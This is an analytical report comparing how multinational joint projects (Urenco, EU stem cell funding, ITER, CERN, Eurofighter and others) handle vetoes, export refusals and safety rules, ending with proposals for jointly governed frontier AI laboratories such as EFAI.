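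Sealing the machines protects the design but does not control how the buyer uses them. An operator could in principle reconnect sealed centrifuges to make bomb material, so the plants still need inspections. Britain promised in 1988 that the three governments would ensure Almelo's safeguards applied to any American plant (Hansard (1988)). The United States and France were also fairly low-risk customers for sealed machines. Both already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment expertise, so they had much less reason to open a machine and copy it than Pakistan would have had in the 1970s.

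### Ownership and Britain's military request

By the end of 2012, Urenco's capacity was almost 17 million separative work units a year, nearly fifty times the founders' initial plan (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Britain and the Netherlands were then planning to sell their shares, but in 2026 each still owned a third. Two German power companies, RWE and E.ON, own the rest. The German government owns none of the company but has a full vote in the Joint Committee.

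On 29 June 2026, Urenco announced that Britain had asked it to help re-establish production of reactor fuel for defence. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making its own in 1962 and has since depended on the United States, which ended production in 1992 and has been using up its stocks.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) concludes that the treaties do not forbid Britain's plan. The Treaty of Almelo bars the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but not for submarine fuel. Britain could also build a separate plant outside Urenco, since the ban on competing with the company covers only commercial enrichment. The Joint Committee's veto covers transfers out of the three countries, so the committee has no express power to stop centrifuges from going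 to a British plant.

Article IV gives the partners a stronger argument than the panel suggests. A state may use information it received under the treaty only for the purposes of the collaboration, unless the partners agree otherwise. Germany could argue that submarine fuel is not one of those purposes. Britain could reply that the treaty defines the collaboration broadly as enriching uranium, or that its partners had already agreed to defence uses.

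The Dutch foreign minister's account supports the second reply. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Berendsen (2026) told parliament that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence. The panel found it unclear whether anyone had documented this reservation at the time. Berendsen also wrote that Urenco had to cooperate and that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. The Dutch government gave no sign that it would seek parliament's approval.

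The partners could still try to block the plan through ETC, which Urenco and Orano own equally. The Netherlands, Germany or France could instruct its representatives to vote against supplying the centrifuges. Such a vote would technically be an internal company matter, so the public might learn little about it. France is unlikely to object, since its ETC centrifuges enrich uranium for naval reactors. Germany had issued no public statement by July 2026.

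Britain also has a voluntary moratorium on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons. If it starts making weapons-grade uranium for submarines, it will need a way to show other states that none of the uranium goes into warheads.

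## European Union funding of embryonic stem cell research

European Union governments have never agreed that research on human embryonic stem cells is acceptable, though their common budget supports it. Since 2006, the Union has refused to fund a few kinds of work in any member country and left the rest to national law. It pays for research on the cells, but not for destroying embryos to obtain them.

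### The cells and the national laws

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. Scientists take them from a blastocyst, an embryo of about a hundred cells, five or six days after fertilisation. Removing the cells normally destroys the embryo. The embryos are usually left over from fertility treatment, and the donors must consent. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative "One of us"* (2014) explains that the cells can then multiply indefinitely as a "cell line", which laboratories can freeze and ship. Researchers therefore almost always use existing lines.

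Doctors hope to use embryonic stem cells to replace damaged tissue in diseases such as Parkinson's. Opponents of the research prefer adult stem cells or ordinary adult cells that scientists have reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones. In 2014, the European Commission replied that nobody could yet produce reprogrammed cells to clinical standard. That argument is weaker now that Japanese doctors have tested such cells in Parkinson's patients.

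In 2014, 18 of the 28 member states permitted research on embryonic stem cells under conditions, three prohibited it, and the rest had no specific law. Britain, then a member, licensed scientists to make new stem cell lines and even to create embryos for research. Germany forbade both, and its Stem Cell Act of 2002 allowed researchers with a permit to import only lines made abroad before 1 January 2002. The cut-off was meant to prevent German demand from leading to the destruction of more embryos.

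*EU's stem cell decision sounds alarm bells in Germany* (European Sources Online, 2006) reports that the Union's decision to fund this research prompted warnings that Germany's restrictions would harm German science and industry. In 2008, the German parliament moved the cutoff date for importable stem cell lines to 1 May 2007. It also limited the law to cells inside Germany, which reassured German scientists who had feared prosecution for working with foreign partners on newer lines.

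### The 2006 compromise

The Seventh Framework Programme was the Union's research budget for 2007 to 2013, worth about 50.5 billion euros. Stem cell research was a tiny part of the Union's research spending, and had received 0.4 per cent of the money for health research under the previous programme. But the governments had to vote on the programme as a whole, so a dispute over stem cells could delay all of it.

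A few days before ministers met on 24 July 2006, Mallinder (2006) reported in the newspaper European Voice that Austria, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland and Slovakia could together block an agreement. Under the voting weights of the time, blocking required 90 of the 321 votes, and the seven countries had 109.

The research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, broke the deadlock with a commitment that CORDIS's *Stem cell compromise allows approval of FP7 by Council* quotes in full. The Commission would "continue with the current practice" and would not propose funding for any project that included destroying embryos, even to obtain stem cells. It could still fund "subsequent steps" involving the cells, so a project could use an existing cell line.

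Germany accepted this. Its research minister, Annette Schavan, had insisted on "no financial incentive for the killing of embryos". Italy's minister, Fabio Mussi, then said Italy would also support the text, and the other ministers applauded. Austria, Lithuania, Malta, Poland and Slovakia voted against, according to the Council press release in Times Higher Education's *Seventh Research Framework Programmes* (2006). These five countries had 54 votes, and adding either Germany or Italy would have brought them only to 83, so they needed both to block the text.

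Germany gained less than its change of position suggests. Pincock observed in *EU won't stop funding stem cell research* that the deal largely preserved existing practice. Germany's formal statement, in Times Higher Education's *Revised Statements for the Minutes on the "I/A" Item Note* (2006), called the provisions "still insufficient" but approved the programme because of its importance for European research. Austria also praised the programme but refused to approve it because it allowed funding for research on embryonic stem cells. Poland considered any use of them a departure from "basic moral standards". Because countries voted on the whole budget at once, it was hard for them to oppose a small part of it.

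CORDIS's *EU stem cell deal receives mixed response* reported that some critics thought the compromise too restrictive and others thought it immoral. The Union nevertheless kept the same arrangement in Horizon 2020, its programme for 2014 to 2020. No government voted against that programme in the Council, although two abstained.

### The rule in Horizon Europe

The current programme, Horizon Europe, runs from 2021 to 2027. Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) excludes three fields of research for everyone:

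- cloning humans for reproduction
- changing human genes in a way that descendants could inherit
- creating embryos solely for research or to obtain stem cells

The Union also does not fund research that every member state prohibits, wherever the research takes place. If only some member states forbid an activity, the Union does not fund that activity in those states.

The first of these rules is weak, because the Union could still fund a technique in one member state even if the other 26 banned it. In the ethics review of astronaut experiments, by contrast, the strictest reviewer tends to set the limit for everyone. The second rule protects each country's ban only within its own territory.

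Article 18 does not mention the destruction of spare embryos, although this was the central issue in 2006. According to guidance from BOKU, a university in Vienna, the exclusion of such destruction from EU funding is in the model grant agreement, the standard contract for projects. The Commission draws up this contract with member states, so changing it would not require a new law. A government that regards the exclusion as a condition of its support might reasonably want it in the regulation.

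Under Article 19, every project that uses human embryos or embryonic stem cells must also pass an ethics assessment, which the Commission or another funding body carries out with help from ethics experts. Applicants describe how national authorities will license and control the work, and must obtain local approvals before it starts. The Commission can reject or later end a project that does not meet the ethics requirements.

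Under Horizon 2020, scientific reviewers also considered whether a project needed embryonic cells. A committee of member state representatives then voted on its funding, but no single government could block a project.

The Commission reported in 2014 that it had found no breaches in the Seventh Framework Programme and that no project had used Union money to create a new cell line. Independent experts had audited six projects, about a tenth of the 61 grants the Commission listed. These findings are encouraging, but the sample was small and the Commission was reporting on its own programme.

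### A project in three countries

Suppose laboratories in three member states want to grow retinal cells to treat blindness. State A lets scientists make new cell lines. State B follows the German model and allows only imported lines made before May 2007. State C bans all research on human embryonic stem cells. If the project passes its ethics assessment, the Union could fund the following work:

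| Work | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a new line from a spare embryo | No, though it is legal there | No | No |
| Growing retinal cells from a line made in 2015 | Yes | No | No |
| Growing retinal cells from a line made in 2001 | Yes | Yes, with a national permit | No |
| Growing retinal cells from reprogrammed adult cells | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The laboratory in State C can still join by working on reprogrammed cells, which its partners can compare with embryonic ones. The three states do not have to agree on the moral status of an embryo, but the scientists have to plan around the differences. If the 2001 line turns out to be unsuitable, the laboratory in State B cannot simply order the newer one from State A.

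State A could also pay for a new stem cell line with its own money, then let its laboratory study the line with Union money. Ethics reviewers might ask whether the new line was necessary, but Article 18 does not forbid splitting the costs this way. Opponents of the research find this distinction between destroying the embryo and using its cells especially hard to accept.

### Paying for what the law at home forbids

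Taxpayers in State C help pay for research in State A that would be illegal at home. They may believe this makes them complicit in destroying embryos, even though their money pays only for the steps that follow. *The European Citizens' Initiative One of Us challenges the European institutions*, an article by the campaign group C-Fam, calls the Union's position contradictory because the Union finances research that presupposes the destruction of embryos while claiming not to encourage it.

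The small sums involved do not resolve this objection, since someone who thinks the research is wrong in principle will not want to pay even a few cents for it. The funding rule's separation between making a cell line and using it does not fully resolve it either. In the *Brüstle* case of 2011, the Court of Justice ruled that an invention cannot be patented if it requires the prior destruction of embryos, even if that happened long before. Patent law therefore takes account of where the cells came from. The Commission replied that the judgment dealt only with patents, and not with whether scientists may do such research or the Union may fund it. That is legally correct, but it does not explain why the origin of the cells should matter less for funding.

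Funding later research could also increase demand for new lines, which would conflict with Schavan's condition. The Commission pointed out that existing lines multiply indefinitely and that it supports a European registry to help scientists find them. Reusing existing lines probably reduces the number of new ones, but a cut-off date like Germany's would give a firmer guarantee. However, a cut-off would prevent Union-funded scientists from using better lines made later, and governments can move the date, as Germany did.

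Defenders of the arrangement reply that a shared budget always pays for things some contributors dislike. If each state could veto the research it forbids at home, State C could block Union funding for research in State A on moral grounds, even though State A's taxpayers also contribute. Under the Union's treaties, a joint research programme does not prevent member states from pursuing their own research policies, so State A can fund work that the Union will not, and State C can keep its ban.

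This is a good argument against giving State C a veto, but it does not show that State C's taxpayers share no responsibility. An exemption from payment might help. Reserving State C's contribution for other research would change only the accounting, because the Union could use more of the other states' money for stem cells. Reducing the contribution, as CERN does when a member stays out of an optional programme, would be a real exemption. But other governments would then want exemptions for research they disliked, and the Union would have to negotiate each of their contributions separately.

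### The One of Us initiative

Opponents of the funding tried to change the rule through a European citizens' initiative, which lets at least a million citizens ask the Commission to propose a law. The Commission registered their initiative, One of Us, on 11 May 2012, according to its *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2014). It gathered more than 1.7 million signatures. The organisers wanted the Union to stop funding any activity that destroyed human embryos or presupposed their destruction. Besides stem cell research, this covered development aid that might pay for abortions.

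The Commission refused on 28 May 2014. It argued that the Union already did not fund the destruction of embryos, and that research on existing stem cell lines might lead to treatments for serious diseases. Parliament and the Council had also approved the Horizon 2020 rules only months earlier, with 533 members of Parliament in favour and 29 against. The Commission promised to consult its ethics advisers again once fully equivalent alternatives to embryonic cells became available. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the European Union, regretted the decision.

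In their *Application under Articles 263 and 265* (2014), the organisers of One of Us asked the General Court of the European Union to annul the Commission's refusal to propose a law. The court rejected the case in April 2018. It accepted that organisers can challenge such a refusal, but held that an initiative cannot force the Commission to propose a law. The court's *Press Release No 52/18* (2018) adds that the Commission had made no "manifest error" in weighing the dignity of embryos against the needs of medical research.

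The organisers lost their appeal in December 2019. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 160/19* (2019) says that an initiative invites the Commission to act but does not oblige it to, and that judges would review its choice only to a limited extent. Vogiatzis (2020), in *The Commission's 'Communication' on a Successful European Citizens' Initiative*, considered the judgment balanced and welcomed the courts' power to review such refusals. But a test of manifest error catches only extreme mistakes, so the rulings did not decide whether the Commission's moral judgement was right. ECLJ's *One of us vs the European Commission*, a commentary from the campaigners' side, called the 2018 ruling "an institutional victory and an ethical defeat".

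### The proposed successor

The proposed programme for 2028 to 2034 would keep the main funding rule. Article 21 of the draft regulation, published by the Council of the European Union, repeats the three common exclusions and the two limits based on national law. Like the current regulation, it does not expressly exclude the destruction of spare embryos. The sentence allowing stem cell research appears in a list of activities that are not eligible for funding, but its wording suggests that this placement is a mistake rather than a new ban.

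The draft regulation omits the current duty to conduct an ethics review of every project that uses human embryos or embryonic stem cells. Applicants would have to provide an ethics self-assessment and details of their licences only in funding rounds that the Commission's work programme identifies. The Commission could still require these for all stem cell research, but the regulation itself would no longer do so. This matters to governments that accepted the funding partly because each project was checked.

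The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reported that the European Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026 and wanted to raise the budget from 175 billion to 200 billion euros. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the regulation, so governments can still press to have the exclusion of embryo destruction or compulsory ethics review written into it.

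## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The most important difference between the cases is how much of a project one country's refusal can stop, which depends more on the technology than on the voting rules. The European Union can let one country refuse stem cell research at home without stopping it elsewhere, because laboratories in different countries can do different experiments. The Typhoon partners cannot limit a refusal in this way, because withholding a part such as the centre fuselage prevents the sale of the whole aircraft.

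| Project | Whose safety rules apply | Who can refuse | What a refusal stops | Time limit | How a partner leaves | Under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | France's | French regulator; Euratom, on safety votes | The next stage of work on the machine | One year to examine the 2021 request | After ten years, still owing construction costs; Euratom cannot | Regulator refused welding in 2022; Russia stayed |
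| CERN | Its own, certified by France and Switzerland | Probably either host's regulator | Certification of a rule, but not expressly the machine | None | At the end of the financial year after giving notice | Broke with Russia, kept the Joint Institute |
| Space station | NASA's overall rules, each partner's detailed ones | Each partner, for its own modules | Use of that module | None; NASA can decide if time runs out | One year's notice | Agencies disagreed about a leak, then closed the tunnel |
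| Eurofighter | Each state's, with shared evidence | Each of four governments | A whole sale | Two months to object, except for Italy | Memoranda, not a treaty, govern the programme | Germany blocked sales for years; production continued |
| GCAP | All three states' | Each of three governments, on legal or security grounds | A whole sale | None | 12 months after notice | No export dispute yet |
| FCAS fighter | No aircraft to certify | Each of three governments, in exceptional situations | A whole sale | Two months to object | France and Germany agreed to stop | Abandoned in 2026 |
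| Urenco | National rules, plus international safeguards | Each of three governments | Transfers out of the three countries | None | After ten years, with one year's notice | Dutch gave way over Brazil; Khan took designs |
| EU stem cell funding | National licences, plus EU ethics review | Each state at home; a large minority, over the whole budget | Research in that state, or the budget | None; governments renegotiate every seven years | Only by leaving the Union | The 2006 compromise has lasted |

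### Refusals, deadlines and departures

A single refusal can hold up all of ITER or an entire sale of Typhoons. A broad power to refuse is more tolerable when the applicant can remove the reason for the refusal, as ITER could by answering each of the French regulator's objections with better calculations or a repair. Britain had no similar way to resolve Germany's objections to Saudi Arabia as a buyer, and had to wait for the German government to change its mind.

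Few of these agreements set deadlines, and a deadline helps only if something happens when it expires. Under Article III of the Treaty of Almelo, a Urenco partner that wants to start its own commercial centrifuge research must first offer the programme to the joint companies. If they have not accepted within four months, the partner may go ahead, though it must later offer them the results too. The two-month limit on objections to exporting the technology has no such effect, because the export still needs a licence even if the government has not objected.

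A partner can also refuse by leaving, so the treaties impose obligations on departing partners whose contributions the others depend on. Under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement, a member that leaves during operation must pay its share of both construction and dismantling costs. The space station agreement has a specific provision for Canada, which supplies the robotic arm. If Canada leaves, it must give the United States the hardware, drawings, software and spare parts needed to keep using the Canadian equipment, and the United States must compensate it for what it transfers. Under the station, Urenco and GCAP agreements, duties of secrecy continue after a partner leaves because it retains the knowledge it gained.

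### Six methods

Partners have repeatedly dealt with their differences in six ways: adopting one host's law, certifying different rules as equivalent, letting each provider control its own part, requiring consultation before a refusal, withholding sensitive knowledge, and combining common prohibitions with local ones.

Adopting the host country's law and certifying equivalent rules both work for safety, where regulators want roughly the same result. The host's law settles what counts as proof, but it may fit the machine badly, as France's pressure rules did at ITER. Certification lets the people who know the machine write the rules, but enforcement is weak. CERN, for example, submits the definitive safety file only after it has started a new facility. Neither method helps much in disputes over customers, where governments lack a shared aim.

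Letting each provider control its own part works well for moral disagreements about how the parts are used. Japan, for example, can keep military experiments out of its laboratory without persuading the United States to give them up. The method failed to settle the dispute over the leaking Russian tunnel because the danger extended beyond the module.

Consulting partners before refusing a sale is one way to handle disputes over export recipients, and it predates the recent export treaties. A British minister explained that during the Eurofighter's development, the companies had to inform the partner nations before granting licences or making sales to outsiders (Hansard, 1994). The nations could then forbid a sale or attach conditions. That duty to give early notice fell on the companies. The newer treaties also place duties on the government that objects, but it can still refuse.

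Withholding knowledge protects a technology after a sale, as with Urenco's sealed centrifuges. It does not stop an insider such as Khan, and it works badly when a partner joined to learn. Müller and Issel (2026), in *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed*, cite a German broadcaster's report that Dassault's chief executive was reluctant to share sensitive data and patents with Airbus, which was supposed to help design the fighter.

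The European Union combines common and local prohibitions, which lets it fund work that some members forbid. This satisfies governments that want to keep the work off their own territory, but not taxpayers who object to paying for it. It also works only if the project can be divided between countries. Japan's ban on supplying GCAP fighters to countries at war is a local prohibition too, but it could restrict British sales because the fighters contain Japanese parts.

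None of the six methods determines who pays for harm, so partners need separate clauses for that. These clauses can protect partners less than they appear to. For example, the GCAP convention places international liability entirely on the joint organisation, which must also indemnify the partner states. But the partners fund the organisation, so they will probably end up paying any claim that insurance doesn't cover.

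### The arithmetic of vetoes

Suppose an outside customer wants a project's technology and every partner must agree. If each partner independently approves 90 per cent of such requests, four partners will all approve about 66 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and seven about 48 per cent. If blocking a request takes two refusals, four partners will pass about 95 per cent, because requests with a single objector also go through.

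Real governments do not decide independently, because allies often object to the same customers. They also watch one another, so one refusal may encourage a second or make it unnecessary. The middle column below shows the case where each partner still approves 90 per cent, but half of its refusals are for customers whom every partner refuses.

| Partners | One refusal blocks, independent decisions | One refusal blocks, half of refusals shared | Two refusals needed, independent decisions |
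|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 81% | 97% |
| 4 | 66% | 77% | 95% |
| 7 | 48% | 65% | 85% |

If four partners each refused 10 per cent of requests, 90 per cent would pass if they always refused the same customers, but only 60 per cent if their refusals never overlapped. The latter could happen if each partner had a different regional rival. The number of vetoes therefore matters less than how often a partner objects alone.

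The 90 per cent is also hard to measure because companies avoid proposing sales that they expect a partner to block, so governments may look more permissive than they are. The rate can change with an election, as it seems to have done in Germany in 2025. It can also differ between partners, since RAND found that some attach more importance to Typhoon exports than others.

Requiring two refusals makes vetoes less effective when they are meant to catch dangerous requests. Suppose each of four partners independently recognises and refuses 70 per cent of these requests. If one refusal is enough to block a request, 0.8 per cent of dangerous requests get through. If two are needed, 8.4 per cent get through, about ten times as many. A two-refusal rule would also do little for the Typhoon unless governments changed their export laws.

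### Veto players and institutional design

Political scientists have studied the same problem inside states. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a "veto player" as a person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their positions move further apart. Adding a player whose position lies among those of the existing players does not make change harder, because at least one of them would already block any change the new player would block.

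The theory fits the export disputes well. It also implies that what happens if nobody acts is important, because a veto protects the status quo, whatever that is. At CERN, for example, automatic renewal let a minority save the agreement with the Joint Institute.

Ganghof (2003) pointed out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that Tsebelis assumed veto players could not compensate one another. Without that assumption, even many players could agree easily if they cared about different things. Partners in joint projects often make such bargains, because they can trade factories, contracts and senior posts. Britain and West Germany used their influence over the expansion of the Almelo plant to put pressure on the Dutch over Brazil. Bargaining makes agreement easier than the number of vetoes suggests. But it would be a bad way to decide whether a weld is safe, so ITER's members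 were wise to leave that to an outside regulator.

Ganghof also warned that the real veto players can be hard to identify. On paper, the veto players in FCAS were three governments. But Müller and Issel quote the French presidency as saying that the German authorities thought it impossible to put more pressure on the companies. Before the break, RUSI's *FCAS*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, had said that Macron had little influence over Dassault and that Merz governed with a Bavarian party whose home state has most of Germany's combat aircraft industry. Dassault, Airbus and perhaps Bavarian politicians could therefore obstruct an agreement that the governments wanted.

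Ganghof warned that explanations of failure risk circular reasoning when they identify a party that could have blocked a project and infer from its failure that the party wanted to. The explanation of FCAS partly avoids this problem because the companies had stated their demands publicly before the project collapsed.

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal proposed that states design institutions to suit the problems they face. They expected larger contributors to get more control, and arrangements to be more flexible when states are more uncertain about the world.

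The evidence on control is mixed. ITER weights some votes by contribution and NASA leads the station, but CERN gives its largest and smallest contributors one vote each. The prediction about flexibility holds for the lower-level texts but not for the founding treaties, which are very hard to amend even though nobody knew how the machines would behave. For example, France, Switzerland and CERN can change the annexes to their safety agreement at an ordinary meeting, but must repeat the full approval procedure to change the agreement itself. The station's partners similarly left technical details to their agencies. This supports the prediction only weakly, because a prediction that flexibility at any level of a project would confirm is hard to refute.

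### Rival explanations

The rules may matter less than the circumstances in which partners adopted them. A project can last without a dominant partner, as Urenco has for over fifty years with three equal votes. A dominant partner may still help keep a project together. The United States led the International Space Station, and Europe pays nearly half of ITER's construction costs. But a dominant partner does not always have control, since NASA could not simply forbid a Russian repair.

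A shared threat is a weaker explanation. AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) described FCAS as a key test of Europe's ability to work together on defence in the face of a hostile Russia, yet the two countries still abandoned the fighter. CERN and ITER have also kept going without a common enemy.

Money probably explains more. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014) lists each party's costs of several billion dollars among the reasons the space station needed a treaty between governments. High costs encourage states to share a project, and states that have already spent money on it are less willing to leave. FCAS was also expensive, at an estimated 80 to 100 billion euros, but most of that money had not yet been spent.

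The FCAS partners also had alternatives. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) noted that FCAS was already competing with GCAP and with Swedish and Turkish fighters. Dassault said it could develop a combat aircraft alone. ITER's members would have found it much harder to replace their half-built reactor.

Something similar happened before the Eurofighter programme. The RAF's *Eurofighter Typhoon* describes how France disagreed with other European countries over the leadership and engine of a planned new fighter. Britain, Germany and Italy started a separate project. The German and Italian governments then withdrew, but British public money and companies from all three countries kept it going, and it led to a demonstrator that first flew in 1986. Dassault meanwhile developed its own aircraft. France's position in 2026 was therefore not new, which suggests that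 the personalities and politics of the time do not fully explain the end of FCAS.

The methods may have worked partly because the partners had time for them, and this is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Reactors, particle accelerators and fighter jets take decades to build, so partners can tolerate a regulator that takes a year to reply or a safety agreement that takes 18 months to negotiate. When the space station's partners had only hours, during the leak alert of June 2026, NASA protected its astronauts by acting alone. In most of the other disputes, a late answer was still useful.

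### What eight projects cannot show

Tsebelis warned that when there are only a few similar cases, several causes can each explain the same outcome. FCAS had a leadership dispute, conflicting military requirements, secretive companies, weak political control and attractive alternatives. One failure is not enough to tell which of these was decisive. Adding more surviving projects would not solve the problem, because the sample would still leave out projects that governments never started.

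The eight cases also overlap in membership. Germany takes part, directly or through Euratom, in every one except GCAP, which it may join, and France is involved in most of them. The habits these projects share may therefore be specific to a small group of mostly wealthy democracies that have dealt with one another for decades, rather than typical of joint projects in general.

Comparing two methods under the same authority removes some of these differences. The French nuclear regulator oversees ITER through national licensing and CERN through certification, so its competence and general approach to safety are similar in both cases. But ITER has not yet brought in its tritium, so comparing radiation doses at the two sites would not yet show which method protects people better.

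## Proposals for joint frontier AI projects

People who want states to build advanced AI together usually cite CERN as the model, but their plans differ widely. In 2025, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced funding for "gigafactories", large computing centres that scientists and companies would use to develop their own AI models. She called the programme "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Process Excellence Network's *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives, scraps AI Liability Directive*. Others want states to run one laboratory that builds models itself, and a 2023 proposal would forbid everyone else from building the most advanced ones.

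Partners who share only computers need few common rules. But if partners train a frontier AI model together, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, they have to agree on when to release it, who may use it, and who keeps its weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it.

### The European Future AI Initiative

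Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes it as pooling public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. The founders want "sovereign" AI research, meaning research that depends less on foreign suppliers. Von der Leyen told the Paris meeting that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

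The EFAI laboratory's private partners have committed an initial 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding totals over 1 billion euros and that the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

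The governments' main contribution may be computing time. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts this at 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, or about 11,400 chips running continuously. Le Fil IA is an automated news service that publishes without human review, so the figure needs confirmation. If the figure is right and an hour is worth 2 euros, the computing time would be worth 200 million euros a year, more than the private funding. That would give the governments a strong case for having a say in how the laboratory uses it.

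The laboratory will be a non-profit, which describes its purpose more than its legal form. It could be an association under French law, a German company or a body of the European Union, each with different voting rules and subject to different courts. Launching it in Paris doesn't determine which. Its known structure includes an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

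Le Fil IA calls the laboratory "open" and says it will study new AI designs, such as models of the physical world. "Open" could mean that the laboratory publishes papers, lets outside researchers use its computers, or releases model weights. Publishing papers or sharing computers would leave the founders some control over who receives a model, but releasing the weights would permanently give up that control because the founders could not recall the copies.

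All seven states belong to the European Union, so they already share some rules. The Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for companies and other bodies that put frontier models on the market, but it exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Much of the laboratory's work might therefore fall outside the Act until the laboratory releases a model. The Commission's roles could also conflict, because it helped found the laboratory and enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. ITER's regulator has no such conflict, because it has no part in building the reactor.

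The seven also share the Union's regulation on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Most such goods can move freely within the Union, which should help the partners work together. But national authorities license exports to the rest of the world. If the regulation covered one of the laboratory's models, these authorities could disagree about selling it to a customer outside the Union, as they do over arms.

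#### An earlier plan

EFAI probably succeeds the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) lists an initiative with nearly the same name under the Commission's Apply AI Strategy. The two plans have similar backers and research interests. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reports that the earlier plan was also for a non-profit laboratory and that its first priorities included physical AI and "world models". If they are the same project, it gained five member states and launched at least eight months late.

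*Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, quotes the announcement of the earlier plan. The founders wanted to create "the best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world" and to hand over the businesses it nurtured once "private capital can take over". Hürriyet Daily News likewise described the Paris launch as a collaboration to foster start-ups, although the French presidency called it a research laboratory.

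Handing over businesses could weaken the governments' control. If the laboratory trained a powerful model and passed it to a new company in France, the other six states would have no automatic say in who the company's customers were. They would need to write conditions into the transfer, as states that supply weapons do when they require buyers to get consent before re-exporting them.

### Who could join

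The most detailed European proposal is broader than EFAI. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, would start with states from the European Union and the European Economic Area and add trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later in lower membership tiers, without access to sensitive technology. EFAI includes none of those three partners, and only seven of the EU's 27 members are among its founders.

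A second group of proposals would bring together middle-sized powers from around the world. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls them "AI bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI resources but could not match the United States or China alone. Its 29 authors include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several people at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The memo is mainly an argument for pooling resources, not a draft charter.

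Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, proposed in 2025 that the United States lead a partnership with its allies. This would solve the shortage of chips, since the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 5 per cent for the European Union, according to estimates in the bridge-power memo. But it would leave the allies dependent on the United States, whose power over them worries Abecassis and colleagues. If the American government changed its mind, it could damage the project more than any other member could.

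Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued in 2024 for a wider "CERN for AI". Many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian project, though its staff and computers could be in several places. Brundage's plan includes companies because, unlike in particle physics, they already have much of the talent and equipment.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made the most far-reaching proposal, a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. Member states would share the benefits, and developers elsewhere could still make systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately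 leave aside whether states would accept such a ban and what rules would enforce it.

| Proposal | Who would take part | Developers outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI | Seven EU states, the Commission and private partners | Continue |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and EEA states, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Continue |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle-sized powers | Continue |
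| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Continue |
| Brundage | Many countries and companies | Fewer remain if the leading ones join |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | States that sign up | Banned from advanced AI |

### Who would decide on training and release

Under the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, "ultimate control would remain with member countries". A Member Representative Board would protect the institution's mission, and two boards of independent experts would publicly advise it. One would advise on whether the work still served the mission, and the other on "Scaling & Deployment", or making models larger and putting them to use.

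Public advice makes a warning harder for governments to ignore, but they can still override it, unlike a regulator's refusal. If the experts warned that a model was too dangerous to release, member governments that wanted it for their industries could publish the warning and release the model anyway. ITER's members could not overrule the French regulator in this way.

The blueprint favours a Joint Undertaking as the project's legal form, based on an analysis that the Centre for Future Generations commissioned from the advocacy organisation The Good Lobby. A Joint Undertaking is a body that the European Union can set up for research under Article 187 of its founding treaty, often with companies as partners. The Union's Council can create one by adopting a regulation, so the project would not have to wait years, as the space station did, for national parliaments to ratify a new treaty. But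 a body created under Union law might suit Britain or Canada less well than a treaty negotiated between equals.

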